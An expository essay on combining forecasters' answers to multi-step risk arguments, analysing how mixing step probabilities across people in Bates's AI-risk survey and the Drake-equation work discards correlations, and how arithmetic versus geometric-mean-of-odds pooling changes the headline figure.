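# Combining forecasters' answers to the steps of a risk argument: what is lost when different people's numbers are mixed

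## Risk estimates built from steps, and where the mixing of forecasters began

A chain is a risk argument split into steps. Each step has a probability conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and the product of those probabilities is the overall risk. Analysts build chains for disasters that have happened too rarely, if ever, to estimate the risk by counting past cases. They might estimate the chance that a reactor releases radiation by multiplying the chance that a pipe breaks, the chance that the emergency cooling then fails, and the chance that the containment building then gives way. Each step is easier to think about than the whole, and two people who disagree about the overall risk can find which steps they disagree on.

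Some of these numbers come from engineering records, but often they have to come from people, through elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts. When several people answer, someone has to combine their answers into one figure. One method is mixing, which draws each step's probability independently from the pool of answers to that step. A single pass through the chain may therefore use one person's number for the first step and another's for the second. Mixing reached the debate about artificial intelligence in 2022, in a form borrowed from a 2018 paper about extraterrestrial life.

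### A chain about artificial intelligence

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a six-step argument that reviewers and later estimators have filled in with their own numbers. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns the chance that by 2070 AI systems permanently seize power from humanity, and that this is an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically cuts the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, would make and carry out plans, and would understand how gaining power over people would help those plans.

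| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
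| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six steps. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall figure to more than 10% but left the six numbers unchanged.

Every probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps, which accounts for dependence between the events. The chance that two things both happen equals the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first, however closely the two are connected. Suppose two failures each have a 50% chance and the first always causes the second. The chance of both is 50%, which is the first failure's 50% times the second's conditional 100%. Multiplying the two unconditional chances would wrongly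 give 25%.

The conditions also change real answers. In an appendix, Carlsmith shortened the argument and dropped the step about incentives. His probability for step 3 then fell from 40% to 35%, because he expects dangerous systems to look less attractive to deploy when nobody has a strong reason to build them. Anyone answering in this format has to suppose that all the earlier steps have come true, even those they find unlikely, and say what they would then believe. He warned that people may fail to do this and so treat the steps as less connected than they are.

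### The answer table

When several people work through the same chain of steps, their answers form a table with one row per person and one column per step. The smallest useful table has two forecasters and two steps. The numbers here are invented.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Column average | 50% | 50% | |

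An analyst can get a group figure from these answers in three ways. The first, whole-row combination, multiplies each person's own answers and then combines the results across people. Here the average of 81% and 1% is 41%. The second averages each column before multiplying, which gives 50% times 50%, or 25%. The third, mixing, uses one coin toss to choose whose answer to use for step 1 and another for step 2, then multiplies the two answers. The four possible results, 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, are equally likely. Their average is 25%, the same as in the second method, because the draws are independent.

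Each of those four results comes from a composite world, a set of step probabilities produced by mixing and treated as one way the world might be. In the two 9% worlds, one step's probability comes from A and the other's from B, a combination that neither forecaster believes.

If A instead answers 90% and then 10%, and B answers 10% and then 90%, each column still holds one 90% and one 10%. Averaging the columns therefore still gives 25%, and mixing gives the same four results as before. But both forecasters now put the overall risk at 9%, so the two column-based methods give a figure nearly three times too high.

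For two steps, the average of the row products exactly equals the product of the column averages plus the covariance of the columns. The covariance is the product of each person's differences from the two column averages, averaged over people. In the first table, A is 40 points above average on both steps and B is 40 points below on both, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the average of the row products is 25% plus 16 points, or 41%. In the altered table, the covariance is −0.16, so the average is 25% minus 16 points, or 9%.

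This is dependence between answers. People who answer high (or low) on one step tend to do the same on others or, as in the altered table, the opposite. Wording each step "given the earlier ones" does not preserve this dependence under mixing. The wording makes each row's product correct for the person who wrote the row, but mixing combines numbers from different rows.

Such links could easily arise in an argument like the one about AI, because somebody who thinks these systems are hard to control has a reason to answer high on steps 3, 4 and 5 alike. Links in the other direction are also plausible. An optimist who thinks step 3 very unlikely would be very surprised to learn that it had come true, and might then put step 4 at 90%, while a pessimist who expected step 3 would learn little from it. A mixed draw can pair the optimist's low number for step 3 with someone else's moderate number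 for step 4, or the pessimist's high number for step 3 with the optimist's 90% for step 4.

### Averages and simulation

The 41% above is the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities, (81% + 1%) / 2. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which averages the logarithms of the odds, p/(1−p), and converts the result back to a probability. The odds are 0.81/0.19, about 4.26, for 81% and 0.01/0.99, about 0.0101, for 1%. The square root of their product is about 0.21, which converts back to 17%. A single very low answer lowers this average much more than it lowers the arithmetic mean.

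The choice of average is separate from the choice between combining rows and combining columns, though the two are easy to confuse when a headline figure changes. With the geometric mean of odds, combining whole rows gives 17% for the first table and 9% for the altered one, while mixing gives 12.5% for both. Mixing can therefore raise or lower the figure under either average, and the size of the change depends on information that the columns don't contain.

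With two people and two steps, anyone can list all the combinations. Forty-two people, the number who answered the 2022 survey on AI risk, would produce about 5.5 billion combinations over six steps. Analysts therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws inputs at random many times to show the spread of the output. For the two-forecaster table, 10,000 runs would give roughly 2,500 results of 81%, 5,000 of 9% and 2,500 of 1%. Simulation can also be done without mixing, by drawing one forecaster's whole row in each run, which would give 81% about half the time and 1% the other half.

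Correlations between steps can also be lost when the estimates all come from one person. Carlsmith's overall estimate ranged from about 1% with low-end numbers at every step to about 40% with high-end numbers. When he instead sampled from a range for each step, the spread narrowed, and he noted in a footnote that sampling "fails to capture certain sorts of correlations". Independent draws are seldom all high at once, but if the same mistake lay behind several of his numbers, they would all be too low together.

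### The Fermi paradox paper

The 2022 estimate used a method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox by the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The paradox is the conflict between the expectation that the universe should be full of intelligent life and the fact that astronomers have found no sign of it. That expectation is based on the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961 to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy whose signals could be detected. The equation multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fraction of these planets on which life arises, the fraction of those on which intelligence arises, the fraction of intelligent species that send out signals, and the number of years they keep sending them.

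Published answers to the Drake equation range from practically no civilisations to one around almost every star, as Baak and Snoek (2026) note in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, and the high answers make it hard to explain why we have heard from no other civilisation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord thought the problem came from using a single best guess for each factor and treating the product as if it were known. They collected the values earlier writers had proposed for each factor, drew one at random for every factor, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. About 30% of the products were below one civilisation in the galaxy.

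A distribution like this can have a large mean even when an empty galaxy would be unsurprising. If nine draws in ten give 0.001 civilisations and one gives 1,000, the mean is about 100, yet nine times in ten the galaxy almost certainly has no civilisations. The three authors wanted to know the chance that the galaxy is empty, which depends on the whole distribution. A chain of steps for AI risk differs because its product is already a probability.

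They also ran a second model that used their own ranges instead of other people's guesses, so it mixes no forecasters. It gave a 52% chance of fewer than one civilisation in the galaxy and a 38% chance of fewer than one in the observable universe. Baak and Snoek rebuilt the model and traced most of its long tail of tiny values to how it treats one factor, the fraction of habitable planets on which life arises.

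Both models draw the factors independently. On this point the 2018 paper cites *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2015), which describes a case where the conclusion depends on whether the factors are independent. Verendel and Häggström asked what discovering life elsewhere would imply about humanity's prospects. Their argument has three unknown probabilities: that a suitable planet develops primitive life, that primitive life leads to a civilisation like the present human one, and that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. With perhaps 10²² suitable planets and no visible civilisation, the product of the three must be tiny. If the unknowns are independent, finding primitive life raises the estimate of the first and lowers the estimates of the other two, so humanity's prospects look worse. If all three rise and fall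 together, because some universes favour complexity at every level and others at none, the same discovery makes those prospects look better. Verendel and Häggström thought their perfectly linked case "a bit too extreme", but showed that the discovery still improves the outlook when every other combination is given a small weight.

In a blog post, *The Drake equation and correlations*, Sandberg considered physical processes that might link the factors, such as microbes drifting between stars, gamma-ray bursts that sterilise whole regions, and waves of colonisation. None seemed to him to cause massive correlations, and he guessed that the most likely source of a strong correlation would be a spacefaring civilisation altering its surroundings. This is reassuring about clustering in space and time, but it is a weaker answer to Verendel and Häggström. The links they describe arise because learning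 the value of one unknown should change what a person believes about another, and these links could be strong even in a universe with no clusters.

The values in the literature-based model came from authors who had each filled in several factors. Baak and Snoek describe two camps among writers on the Drake equation. One expects the number of civilisations to be roughly the rate of star formation times the lifetime of a civilisation, which requires the fractions in between to be close to one. The other expects one civilisation or fewer. Drawing each factor separately mixes the two camps' numbers. Sandberg has defended this as an advantage, because the correlation between one author's numbers may be unconscious. This defence is fair if authors shade their numbers towards a conclusion they like, but much weaker if the numbers go together because the author has a worked-out view of how life develops.

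In the newest published objection, Baak and Snoek argue that the 2018 calculation ignores the one civilisation known to exist. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is n, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, which is below 5% when n is under 0.051. They rerun the calculation and discard every draw below that limit. This lowers the share of draws with fewer than one civilisation from 48% to 32% for the galaxy, and from 26% to 2.4% for the observable universe. The size of the second drop is less certain than its direction, because the rerun gave 26% for the universe before any draws were discarded, while the 2018 calculation gave 38%.

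Before the objection appeared, Verendel and Häggström had already explained why they left humanity's existence out of their data. They followed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reasoning that all observers will find that they have evolved, whatever the true odds, so the finding seems to favour no value of those odds over another. They added that the matter was unsettled. Baak and Snoek answer this reasoning with the example of a coin that has landed heads many times in a row, where they say the sensible test is how likely the run was before the tosses. The comparison does not address the disputed point, since people can watch a coin land tails but nobody can observe a universe without observers.

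If the limit is right, it also makes the factors dependent on one another, even though the program drew each one separately. The reported percentages imply that the limit removes about a quarter of the draws. A low value for one factor remains only where the others are high enough to make up for it.

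## The 2022 estimate that mixed the answers of 42 people

In late 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, applied the Fermi paradox method to a multi-step argument about AI risk. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. Bates arrived at 1.6%. The fund wanted arguments that would change its estimate, and it counted a move below 7% or above 35% as a major update and a move to 3% as a drastic one.

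Bates first looked for any model that put a number on each step in a chain from the invention of AI to catastrophe. In the replies to *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates* (Froolow, 2022), Erich Grunewald pointed to a spreadsheet in which Carlsmith's reviewers had entered their own numbers for Carlsmith's steps. That gave Bates eleven sets of answers, from Carlsmith and ten reviewers, but all for the same chain. The question was also slightly different from the contest's, since it covered only the years up to 2070 and allowed for the possibility that nobody builds such systems at all. Bates therefore ran a new survey.

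### The survey

Forty-two people responded, recruited through the blog Astral Codex Ten and two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Fourteen described themselves as full or marginal experts. The questions followed Carlsmith's chain with two main changes. Bates dropped the step about whether such systems become possible, because the contest took AGI as given. Bates also added a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately order an AI to cause, because the contest asked only about AI that nobody controls.

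| Step, given AGI and the steps above | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real tasks | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| 2. Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| 3. Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| 4. AGI meets "high-impact" inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
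| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, when Bates asked for it directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Every row except the product is a geometric mean of odds. "Aligned" here means that a system pursues what its builders want.

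A low answer to step 3 is easy to misread. Somebody who answers 10% expects people to use AGI for mass destruction, and this lowers their product only because the chain leaves such disasters out. Some of the low-risk worlds in Bates's results are therefore low-risk only if those disasters are ignored.

Step 5 accounts for a little over half of the gap between the experts and the whole group, though Bates attributed almost all of it to that step. Replacing the whole group's 57.0% for step 5 with the experts' 75.9% raises the product of the group's chain from 18.7% to 24.9%. Most of the remaining gap comes from step 3.

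Bates listed several faults in the survey. Respondents disagreed about what "aligned" meant. Some assumed that no other disaster would strike humanity first and others did not, which Bates thought made the answers slightly too high on average. Ten people expected AGI in 2070 or later, although the contest wanted them to assume an earlier date. Thomas Kwa, replying to the call for respondents, *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey* (Froolow, 2022), answered 70% to the question about disempowerment but gave more than 80% to a differently worded claim about a "sufficiently capable" misaligned AI. Rewording a question could evidently change an answer by ten points or more.

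The form also accepted only single numbers. Someone who thought step 5 was either nearly certain or nearly impossible, but couldn't tell which, would have to write something like 50%, the same as someone who thought it was a toss-up. Some respondents told Bates that their real beliefs had two peaks like this. The spread in the answer table therefore measures how much people disagreed, but not how unsure each of them was.

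Before the simulation, Bates changed every answer of 0% to 1% and every answer of 100% to 99%. The odds of a certain event are infinite, so the geometric mean of odds can't be calculated when an answer is 100%. Bates reasoned that people who write 100% mean "almost completely certain". No other answer changed, so an answer of 99.9% ended up higher than an answer of 100%. The choice of 1% is arbitrary but matters only modestly. Using 0.1% instead would lower the final geometric mean of odds by about a twentieth for each zero in the table.

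### Five thousand draws

Bates's spreadsheet then produced 5,000 composite worlds by mixing the 42 people's answers. About 38% of the results fell into Bates's lowest category of risk and about another 13% were under 3%, so just over half were below the figure that the Future Fund would have found drastic. About 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean of odds was 1.6% and the arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

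Bates thought the 1.6% mattered less than the shape of the distribution, and preferred to report that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%. Bates added that a pessimist could conclude from the same results that anyone who learns we are not in one of the low-risk worlds should become much more worried.

Low results pile up because a single low draw can cut the product by any factor, but even a draw of 100%, the highest possible, only leaves the product of the other draws unchanged. Bates explained this with an imaginary chain whose typical answer at every step is 60%. Six draws of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one draw is 10% instead, the product falls to a sixth of that, or 0.8%. If one draw is 100% instead, the product rises only to 7.8%. About four of the other five draws would have to be 100% to undo a single draw of 10%.

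This explains the many low results, but it does not lower the arithmetic mean. With independent draws, that mean is still the product of the column means, so it can be calculated without a simulation. At a commenter's request, Bates multiplied the arithmetic means of the six columns and got 9.74%, against 9.65% from the simulation. He attributed the small difference to questions that some people had left blank.

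Bates described the main result as a fall from 18.7% to 1.6% once the calculation took uncertainty into account. Both figures use the geometric mean of odds, but the 18.7% comes from averaging each column before multiplying, and the 1.6% from averaging the products. In a column, an answer of 99% has odds of 99 to 1 and exactly offsets an answer of 1%. When the answers are multiplied, a 99% leaves the product of the other five numbers almost unchanged, and hardly any products come out near 99% to balance the ones near zero. The same happens in the first table of two forecasters above, where the geometric mean of odds gives 25% if taken before multiplying and 12.5% if taken over the mixed products. With the arithmetic mean at both stages, the survey's figure barely changes.

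Bates told one commenter that almost every respondent thought the overall risk was higher than 1.6%. Researchers in the field also gave higher figures. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports their answers to two questions about existential risk from AI. The means were about 30% and 40%, the medians were 20% and 30%, and the lowest figure from any of the 44 respondents was 1.9%. Bates replied that writers on the Drake equation had nearly all been wrong too, until Sandberg, Drexler and Ord pointed out what they had missed. The comparison is weak because people who give a probability of catastrophe have already answered the question at issue, unlike writers who estimated a number of civilisations.

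Bates also used the composite worlds to choose research priorities, by finding the steps that differed most between worlds with products under 3% and those with products over 35%. Steps 3 and 5 stood out. Because a catastrophe caused deliberately would still count, Bates recommended more work on step 5, whether people could contain a misaligned AI. But the program drew each column separately, so the steps that differ most between low and high products are the ones on which people's answers were most spread out. This spread is in ratios, so a gap between 5% and 50% counts as much larger than one between 50% and 95%. Disagreement may be a good reason to study a step, but the comparison adds no evidence about how the steps work together.

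### What the author's checks could detect

Bates reran the simulation on other sets of numbers. With the 14 experts alone, 35% to 40% of the composite worlds had a risk under 3%, instead of about half, and the geometric mean of odds was higher than 1.6%. The share under 3% was also 35% to 40% in a second run, which used the answers of Carlsmith and the ten reviewers, with the chance of AGI set to 100% and all the other odds multiplied by 1.5 to match the Future Fund's overall figure. Bates admitted that this adjustment had "no methodological justification". A third run, on the same answers without adjustment, again produced many more low-risk worlds than high-risk ones.

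These runs are good evidence that the lopsided shape does not come from the wording of one survey or the habits of one group of respondents. But they all mix answers by drawing each step from a different person, so they can't show whether mixing distorts the result. If it does, it could distort all of them in the same direction.

Bates also tested the program on inputs with almost no uncertainty. He took Carlsmith's own six probabilities, made 20 copies of each with random changes of at most 1%, and ran the simulation on those. The result was close to Carlsmith's 5%, as it should have been. So the spreadsheet multiplies correctly, and the skew appears only when the answers differ widely. But this check could not have exposed a problem with mixing either, because it makes little difference whose answer the program draws when all the answers are nearly the same.

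The last check shortened the chain from six steps to four by merging two pairs. Bates reasoned that permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe may be too closely linked to be drawn separately, and that any real-world deployment may already expose an AI to high-impact inputs. Very low results became somewhat rarer, and the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. Of all Bates's planned checks, this one came closest to testing the mixing, because it multiplied each person's own answers within a merged pair and so preserved the link between them. It still cut the links between the merged steps and the others, including any link between thinking alignment hard and thinking a misaligned AI impossible to contain.

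### The dispute over averages

The Future Fund had defined its probabilities as betting odds it would consider fair, so how much Bates's result mattered depended on which average was used. A risk of 1.6% would have been a drastic change from 15%, whereas 9.65% was inside the 7% to 35% band and would have changed little.

The commenters who wanted the arithmetic mean treated Bates's 5,000 composite worlds as equally likely to be the real one. The chance of catastrophe is then the chance of being in each world times the risk there, summed over all the worlds, which equals the arithmetic mean. One commenter showed that the high end of the distribution was enough to rule out 1.6%. In Bates's results, 7.6% of the worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, about 2.7%, to the total, so someone who accepts the distribution can't consistently bet as though the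 risk were 1.6%.

Another commenter made the point with coins. A fair coin decides which of two biased coins to toss next, one that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance of heads on the second toss is 50%. The geometric mean of 99% and 1% is 9.9%, for heads and likewise for tails, so the two chances don't add up to 100%. This is a sound objection to the geometric mean of probabilities, but Bates had used the geometric mean of odds, which gives the correct 50% because odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 cancel. The essay had mostly said just "geometric mean", and Bates corrected the wording.

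The same commenter's next example does count against the geometric mean of odds. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the player does not know which. The player wins $80 if both land heads and loses $20 otherwise, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, and a player who keeps taking the bet, with a new second coin each time, gains an average of $5 per bet. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, which implies an average loss of $11 per bet, so a player who relied on it would turn down a profitable bet.

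Bates accepted that the arithmetic mean was right for the coins, and claimed only a "weak supposition" that the geometric mean of odds should be the default for forecasts. Answers of 99% and 99.99% have almost the same effect on the arithmetic mean, although the odds of the second are about a hundred times higher. Bates's main defence was that any single average hides information a decision-maker needs. Suppose an estate agent warns a buyer that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that a bad electrician wired some of the houses, and that those have a 50% chance of fire while the rest have a 1% chance. The buyer should find out who wired the house, then either sell it or stop worrying, because a plan designed for a 10% risk suits neither case.

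The example is a good reason to find out more, but it does not support the 1.6% figure. Until the buyer learns who did the wiring, the chance of a fire this year is still 10% (Smith would have wired about 18% of the houses), and the buyer should use that number to decide how much to pay for insurance. Using the geometric mean of odds for the same houses, about 2%, would leave the buyer badly underinsured.

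The dispute resumed in September 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its own contest. Schukraft (2023) wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. In the comments, Zach Stein-Perlman called the geometric mean of odds an irrelevant statistic and said that the headline should have been the arithmetic mean, which he rounded to 9.7%. Ted Sanders complained that a single answer of 0% would reduce the whole estimate to zero, though Bates's floor of 1% had prevented that.

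Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean of odds in the same thread. He argued that the arithmetic mean has the opposite fault, because one person in ten who is sure of disaster keeps the average at 10% or more, whatever the other nine think. In his view, anyone who answers 0% is not taking the question seriously, and an analyst can leave that person out or pull extreme answers in to the 5th and 95th percentiles. His strongest argument was that the geometric mean of odds had produced the most accurate group forecasts, by both of the usual scoring rules, on complex events whose outcomes are now known.

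Sevilla had already made a theoretical argument on the same side. If several people see the same new evidence, the result should be the same whether they update before or after pooling their forecasts. If two forecasters are at 50% and 10%, evidence that triples the odds moves their odds from 1 and 1/9 to 3 and 1/3, which are probabilities of 75% and 25%. The geometric mean of the odds also triples, from 1/3 to 1. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities rises from 30% to 50%, but tripling the odds of 30% would have given 56%, so the arithmetic mean depends on whether the forecasters update or pool first.

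Both sets of arguments are good, but they apply to different things. Sevilla's evidence is about pooling the opinions of people who have each thought about the whole question. The coin examples are about possible states of the world, where one is real and nobody knows which. Sevilla had himself advised using the arithmetic mean to combine models whose assumptions exclude one another. The commenter who gave the coin examples accepted the geometric mean of odds for pooling forecasts, and wanted the arithmetic mean for the uncertainty that remained. Bates applied a rule for pooling opinions to 5,000 composite worlds, most of which match nobody's opinion, and then described those worlds as ways things might really be. Worlds described that way should be combined with the arithmetic mean.

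The argument over averages also distracted from what Sevilla considered the core problem, "assuming independence over the predictions at each stage". He would have calculated an overall probability from each person's own answers, then combined those probabilities using the geometric mean of odds. After rereading the essay, Sanders agreed that assuming independence was the greater error.

### One person's answers are linked

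A commenter on the original essay had made the same objection with an example. Aida gives each of the six steps 10%, so her overall risk is one in a million. Bjorn gives each 99%, so his is about 94%. The arithmetic mean of the two totals is 47%. The commenter compared this with 0.4%, intending to show the effect of splitting each person's view into separate steps. But 0.4% is the geometric mean of odds of the same two totals, so the comparison changed the averaging method and kept each person's answers together. Mixing their answers, by taking the arithmetic mean at each step and multiplying the results, gives 2.6%.

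The gap between 47% and 2.6% is still very large, and the reasoning behind the objection holds. Aida and Bjorn probably differ on all six steps because they have different pictures of how AI will develop. Mixing their answers treats their six disagreements as independent, and nearly always produces worlds in which each is right about some steps and wrong about others. The commenter added that if Bjorn turned out to be wrong about the first step, his later answers would deserve less weight too, which independent draws can't reflect.

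Bates had anticipated some of this, writing in the essay that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, if the best route to AGI turned out to be copying a human brain in software, alignment might be easy, because the machine would start out with human values. The draw for the alignment step should therefore depend on the draw for how AGI arrives. Bates tried to build such a dependence into the simulation, concluded that the problem was not fatal, and left the repair to "a better statistician than me".

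Bates replied to the commenter that the objection was "unquestionably the strongest argument" against the method, and posted a table of the correlations between the six columns, marking those with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. There was more correlation than chance would produce, mostly involving the alignment step and more often positive than negative. Bates judged it too weak to change the conclusion, partly because shortening the chain had changed little. For Aida and Bjorn, Bates still thought 0.4% was the better summary, because the arithmetic mean would hardly change if Aida's answer were 1% instead of one in a million.

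The table is less reassuring than the commenter thought. With 42 respondents, a correlation must reach about 0.3 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The six columns make 15 pairs, and modest positive correlations among them, each too small to be significant, can together have a large effect on a product of six numbers. Another commenter pointed out that Bates should have correlated the logarithms of the answers, because the steps are multiplied together.

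A different commenter proposed a more direct test, and Bates already had everything needed to run it. If people's answers to the six questions are unrelated, the program's products should look similar whether it multiplies answers from six random people or all six answers from one person.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing, 5,000 draws | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Whole-row combination, 42 people | 17.3% | 2.3% |

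The results did not match. Some of the difference could come from blank answers, which mixing skips over, but Bates accepted the comparison as a reasonable rule of thumb. Bates concluded that correlation might be "depressing the actual result by about 50%, give or take", and did not consider this a fatal problem when the uncertainty covered a factor of ten or more.

For the contest, it matters which side of the Future Fund's figures each estimate falls on. Combining each respondent's answers separately and then taking the arithmetic mean of the results gives 17.3%, slightly above the fund's 15%. By that measure the respondents agreed with the fund, and the lower figure of 9.65% appeared only when Bates mixed their answers. The geometric mean of odds is below 3% either way, so without mixing, the claim that the risk is drastically lower than 15% holds only if one accepts that average.

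Bates considered the survey "quite internally valid" because the risk people gave when asked directly, 23.2%, was close to the 18.7% from multiplying the steps. But the 18.7% is a product of column averages, so it is nobody's own answer. When both are pooled with the geometric mean of odds, people's direct estimates give 23.2% and the products of their own step answers give 2.3%, a tenth as much. Some people may have had routes to catastrophe in mind that the six steps omit. Others may have given step answers that were too low, or direct answers that they had never checked against the steps. Two totals this far apart cannot both be what the group believes, and neither mixing nor whole-row combination can settle which is closer.

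### Leaving out the extreme answers

Another commenter asked how much the result depended on outliers. When Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters, estimated the risk of nuclear war, it dropped the highest and lowest of its seven answers to each question. There was more reason to drop extreme answers from Bates's survey, because the respondents were volunteers who might have been careless or unused to giving probabilities.

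Bates removed the top 10% and bottom 10% of the answers to each question, about four at each end, and ran the simulation again. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Low-risk worlds were still common, but the very lowest results had mostly disappeared. Only step 5, on whether a misaligned AI would end up disempowering humanity, still had answers spread over a factor of ten.

So a handful of low answers to each question contributed more to the 1.6% estimate than the mixing did. Trimming them multiplied the geometric mean of odds by more than four, while keeping each person's answers together multiplied it by about 1.4. The low answers came disproportionately from a few people, and mixing spread them across a large share of the composite worlds. Bates called this an important limitation that the essay had "totally overlooked", but did not claim to know whether trimming was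 right. Some of the people who gave low answers may have been careless and others may have had good reasons, but the survey did not collect their reasons.

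## Measuring how much the mixing changed a result

Bates's last comparison suggested that mixing had roughly halved the arithmetic mean, from 17.3% to 9.65%. Those two figures come from a survey with some blank answers, and they don't show why the gap was that size or how much of it was due to chance. For any table with no blank answers, simple algebra gives the exact gap, and a shuffling test shows how often chance alone would produce one as large.

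### Where the gap comes from

Suppose n people each answer two steps. Mixing can pair any answer to step 1 with any answer to step 2, so it has n² equally likely results, each the product of two answers. These products add up to the sum of the step 1 answers times the sum of the step 2 answers, just as (a + b)(c + d) expands to ac + ad + bc + bd. Dividing by n² shows that the arithmetic mean under mixing is the product of the average answers to each step. The same argument works for six steps.

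For whole rows, each person's answer is the column average plus a deviation, so the answer to step 1 is ā + d and the answer to step 2 is b̄ + e. That person's product is āb̄ + āe + b̄d + de. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the two middle terms vanish when the analyst averages over people. This leaves āb̄ plus the average of de, which is the covariance that made the two methods differ in the two-forecaster tables.

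A third step, with answers c̄ + f, adds more terms. The average of the row products becomes

āb̄c̄ + ā·cov(b, c) + b̄·cov(a, c) + c̄·cov(a, b) + the average of def.

Six steps produce 15 terms for pairs of columns and 42 for larger groups of columns. Bates's table of correlations covered only the pairs.

Small correlations add up quickly. Suppose every column has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) equal to half its average, and every pair of columns has a correlation of 0.2. Each pair adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, to the product of the column averages. The 15 pairs together add 75%, not counting the larger groups. Bates's whole-row mean was 79% above the mixed one, so correlations too weak to reach significance among 42 people could account for the whole difference.

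Such correlations can exist even if nobody's answer to one step influences their answer to another. Suppose a survey is split evenly between two camps. One camp's answers average 90% on both steps and the other's average 10%, and within each camp a person's two answers are unrelated. Across the whole survey the covariance is still 0.16, the same as in the two-forecaster table at the start, because someone's first answer reveals which camp they belong to.

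### Pairing and averaging are separate choices

Aida and Bjorn, the imaginary forecasters who answer 10% and 99% to all six steps, give the effect in its most extreme form.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rows | 47% | 0.40% |
| Mixed answers | 2.6% | 0.10% |

The rows differ only in how the answers are paired, and the columns differ only in which average is used. Mixing divides the arithmetic mean by 18 here, but the geometric mean of odds by only about four.

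Mixing would not change the geometric mean of plain probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, regardless of whose answers are combined. For Aida and Bjorn, the geometric mean is 0.097% in both rows.

Mixing does change the geometric mean of odds. The log odds of p are log p − log(1−p), and mixing changes the average of log(1−p) but not of log p. The log(1−p) term is close to zero when p is small and far from zero when p is near 100%. Bjorn's total of 94%, or odds of 16 to 1, has half the weight in the whole-row average, but only one composite world in 64 takes all six answers from Bjorn. In a survey where nobody's total is near 100%, the log(1−p) term hardly matters, and mixing will leave the geometric mean of odds almost unchanged. A small change in that average is therefore weak evidence that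 people's answers are unrelated.

Which average to use depends on what the numbers stand for, which Bates and the commenters disagreed about. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) addresses this question by matching pooling rules to situations and stakes. Whichever average an analyst chooses, whether to keep the rows together is a separate decision.

### Step averages that multiply to the right answer

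Analysts often want a group figure for each step as well as for the whole chain, so that readers can see where the risk comes from. Simply averaging the answers to each step doesn't work, because those averages multiply to the mixed figure. Analysts can fix this by multiplying each person's weight, after each step, by the probability that person gave for the step, then rescaling the weights to sum to one.

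For Aida and Bjorn, the weights start at 50:50, and the average for step 1 is 54.5%. Multiplying the weights by their step 1 answers, 10% and 99%, and rescaling gives about 9:91, so the average for step 2 is 90.8%. The averages for steps 3 to 6 are 98.1%, 98.9%, 99.0% and 99.0%. The product of all six averages is 47%, which is the whole-row mean.

With rescaled weights, the step averages always multiply to the weighted average of everybody's full product. If a person has starting weight w and answers p₁, p₂ and so on, the average for step 1 is the sum of w·p₁ over people. After rescaling, the average for step 2 is the sum of w·p₁·p₂ divided by the sum of w·p₁. Multiplying the two averages cancels the sum of w·p₁ and leaves the sum of w·p₁·p₂. Later steps cancel in the same way.

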